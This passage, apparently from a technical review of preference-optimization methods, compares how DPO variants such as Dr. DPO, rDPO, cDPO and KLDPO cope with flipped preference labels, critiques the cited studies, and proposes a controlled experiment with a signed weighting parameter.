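| TL;DR, 30% | 1.53 | 1.52 | 1.41 | 0.76 | 20% |
| TL;DR, 40% | 1.50 | 1.37 | 1.41 | 0.85 | 33% |
| HH, 20% | 1.45 | 1.40 | 1.25 | 0.79 | 15% |
| HH, 30% | 1.61 | 1.44 | 1.33 | 0.79 | 24% |
| HH, 40% | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.22 | 0.91 | 39% |

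Dr. DPO, rDPO and the learned weights all beat DPO by wide margins at every flip rate. With 800 comparisons, each of their scores has a standard error of about 0.03, so the choice of prompts can't explain differences this large. The advantage of learning the weights is less certain, because it clearly exceeds the sampling error in only two of the six comparisons with Dr. DPO (TL;DR at 40% flips and HH at 30%).

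The learned weights are also sensitive to how confident the policy must be about a pair before that pair is used to learn them. With a minimum probability of 0.60, which Qu and colleagues use, the score on TL;DR with 20% flips is 1.48. At 0.70 it is 1.34, lower than Dr. DPO's score. On HH with 20% flips, however, 0.70 works better than 0.60. They justify 0.60 by these same comparisons, which gives their method some advantage over methods whose settings were fixed beforehand.

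The table includes no worst-case method, but cDPO offers an indirect comparison because it can shrink margins about as much as worst-case weights do at temperature 1. cDPO loses to DPO in all six settings. IPO, which trains each margin towards a fixed finite target, also loses in all six, with scores from 0.59 to 0.89. If smaller margins are the reason, worst-case weights should also do worse than DPO. TPO has a similar penalty but does well in Jian and Yang's test, perhaps because the test measures whether the policy orders two given responses correctly, which depends only on the sign of the margin. Generated text also depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference model.

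The difference in measurement may also explain why the two studies disagree about rDPO under random flips. Jian and Yang find it best, while Qu and colleagues find it worse than Dr. DPO except on TL;DR at a 40% flip rate.

Qu and colleagues compare each method with DPO at the same flip rate, but DPO itself gets worse as the noise increases. A method's score can therefore rise with the flip rate even though its responses are getting worse. They also did not test the methods without added flips, so their results do not show how much of each method's advantage is unrelated to the added noise. Kim and colleagues did include that condition and found Dr. DPO about level with DPO.

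There is similar reason to doubt the mechanism in the recorded weights. On HH at 40% flips, the learned weights barely distinguish flipped labels from correct ones, yet the policy still scores 1.24 against DPO, so telling the labels apart is unlikely to account for that gain. The weights may slow the policy's fitting of difficult pairs in general, whether their labels are right or wrong. The largest gains also don't occur where the weights separate the labels best. On TL;DR at 20%, the weights halve the flipped labels' influence and the score is 1.48, while on HH at 30% they reduce it by only a fifth and the score is 1.61.

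Hahn and colleagues also recorded the leader's weights over prompts and likewise found that they stayed nearly uniform for most of the run. Nobody could have noticed this without recording the weights. Benchmark scores at the end of training don't show whether the weights settled. Chu and colleagues plot scores after each round and describe a steady rise in the first two, but three rounds are too few to distinguish convergence from oscillation. The most direct evidence of unstable training under worst-case weights still comes from Zhai and colleagues, whose models predicted reoffending and were not language models.

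### A decisive experiment

KLDPO and Dr. DPO differ only in the sign of one number, so a single program could run both. Let each pair's weight be

$$w_i = \frac{\exp(s\,\ell_i)}{\sum_j \exp(s\,\ell_j)}.$$

A positive $s$ gives KLDPO's worst-case weights at temperature $1/s$, a negative $s$ gives Dr. DPO's weights, and $s = 0$ gives ordinary DPO with uniform weights as the control. Everything else can stay the same, including the data, the starting model, the order of the batches and the number of steps. For a comparison that appears many times with a share $q$ of labels for one response, the two earlier formulas for the best margin combine into

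$$u^* = \frac{1}{1+s}\,\log\frac{q}{1-q} \qquad \text{for } s > -1.$$

When 75% of the labels are correct, the margin should be 2.20 at $s = -0.5$, 1.10 at $s = 0$ and 0.55 at $s = 1$. An experiment could check these values directly by repeating some comparisons many times.

The experimenter has to know which labels are wrong, which requires labels from a known reward function or questions with answers that can be checked. Three versions of the same dataset would then separate the dangers that existing studies tend to mix:

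1. Random flips at known rates, such as 0, 10, 20 and 40%.
2. The same number of wrong labels, all placed on pairs where the worse response is longer.
3. No wrong labels, but a change in prompts or preferences between training and testing.

According to the analysis of single comparisons, a negative $s$ should do best with random flips and a positive $s$ after a large enough change in preferences. With biased labels, a negative $s$ should strengthen the wrong rule wherever most labels favour the longer response. If the best value of $s$ were the same in all three versions, the distinction between contamination and distribution shift would matter less in practice than the theory implies.

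A second control would be to compute the weights as usual and then shuffle them among the pairs in each batch. The shuffled weights would be just as uneven but carry no information about which pairs are hard. If a method kept its gain after shuffling, the gain would not come from finding wrong labels or emphasizing difficult pairs. The learned weights on HH with 40% of labels flipped would be a good first case to test.

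The number of runs needed to compare methods depends on the measure. Across the three seed sets of Chu and colleagues, the standard deviation is about 0.7 points for the length-controlled win rate and 4.2 for the raw win rate. These are rough estimates from three runs each, but if they are about right, detecting a 2-point difference with 80% power would take only a handful of runs per method with the length-controlled rate and about 70 with the raw rate. Using the same random seeds for every method would reduce the number if methods tend to do well or badly on the same seeds.

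Each run should record every pair's weight at regular intervals, along with the share of weight on wrong labels and the worst-case loss on the full dataset. It should also save several policies from late in training, because one policy isn't enough to detect a cycle like the one in the two-label game. Every method should get the same number of tuning attempts, on data separate from the final test. The tuning data should contain the same kinds of wrong labels as the training data, because a developer who doesn't know which labels are wrong can't tune on clean ones.
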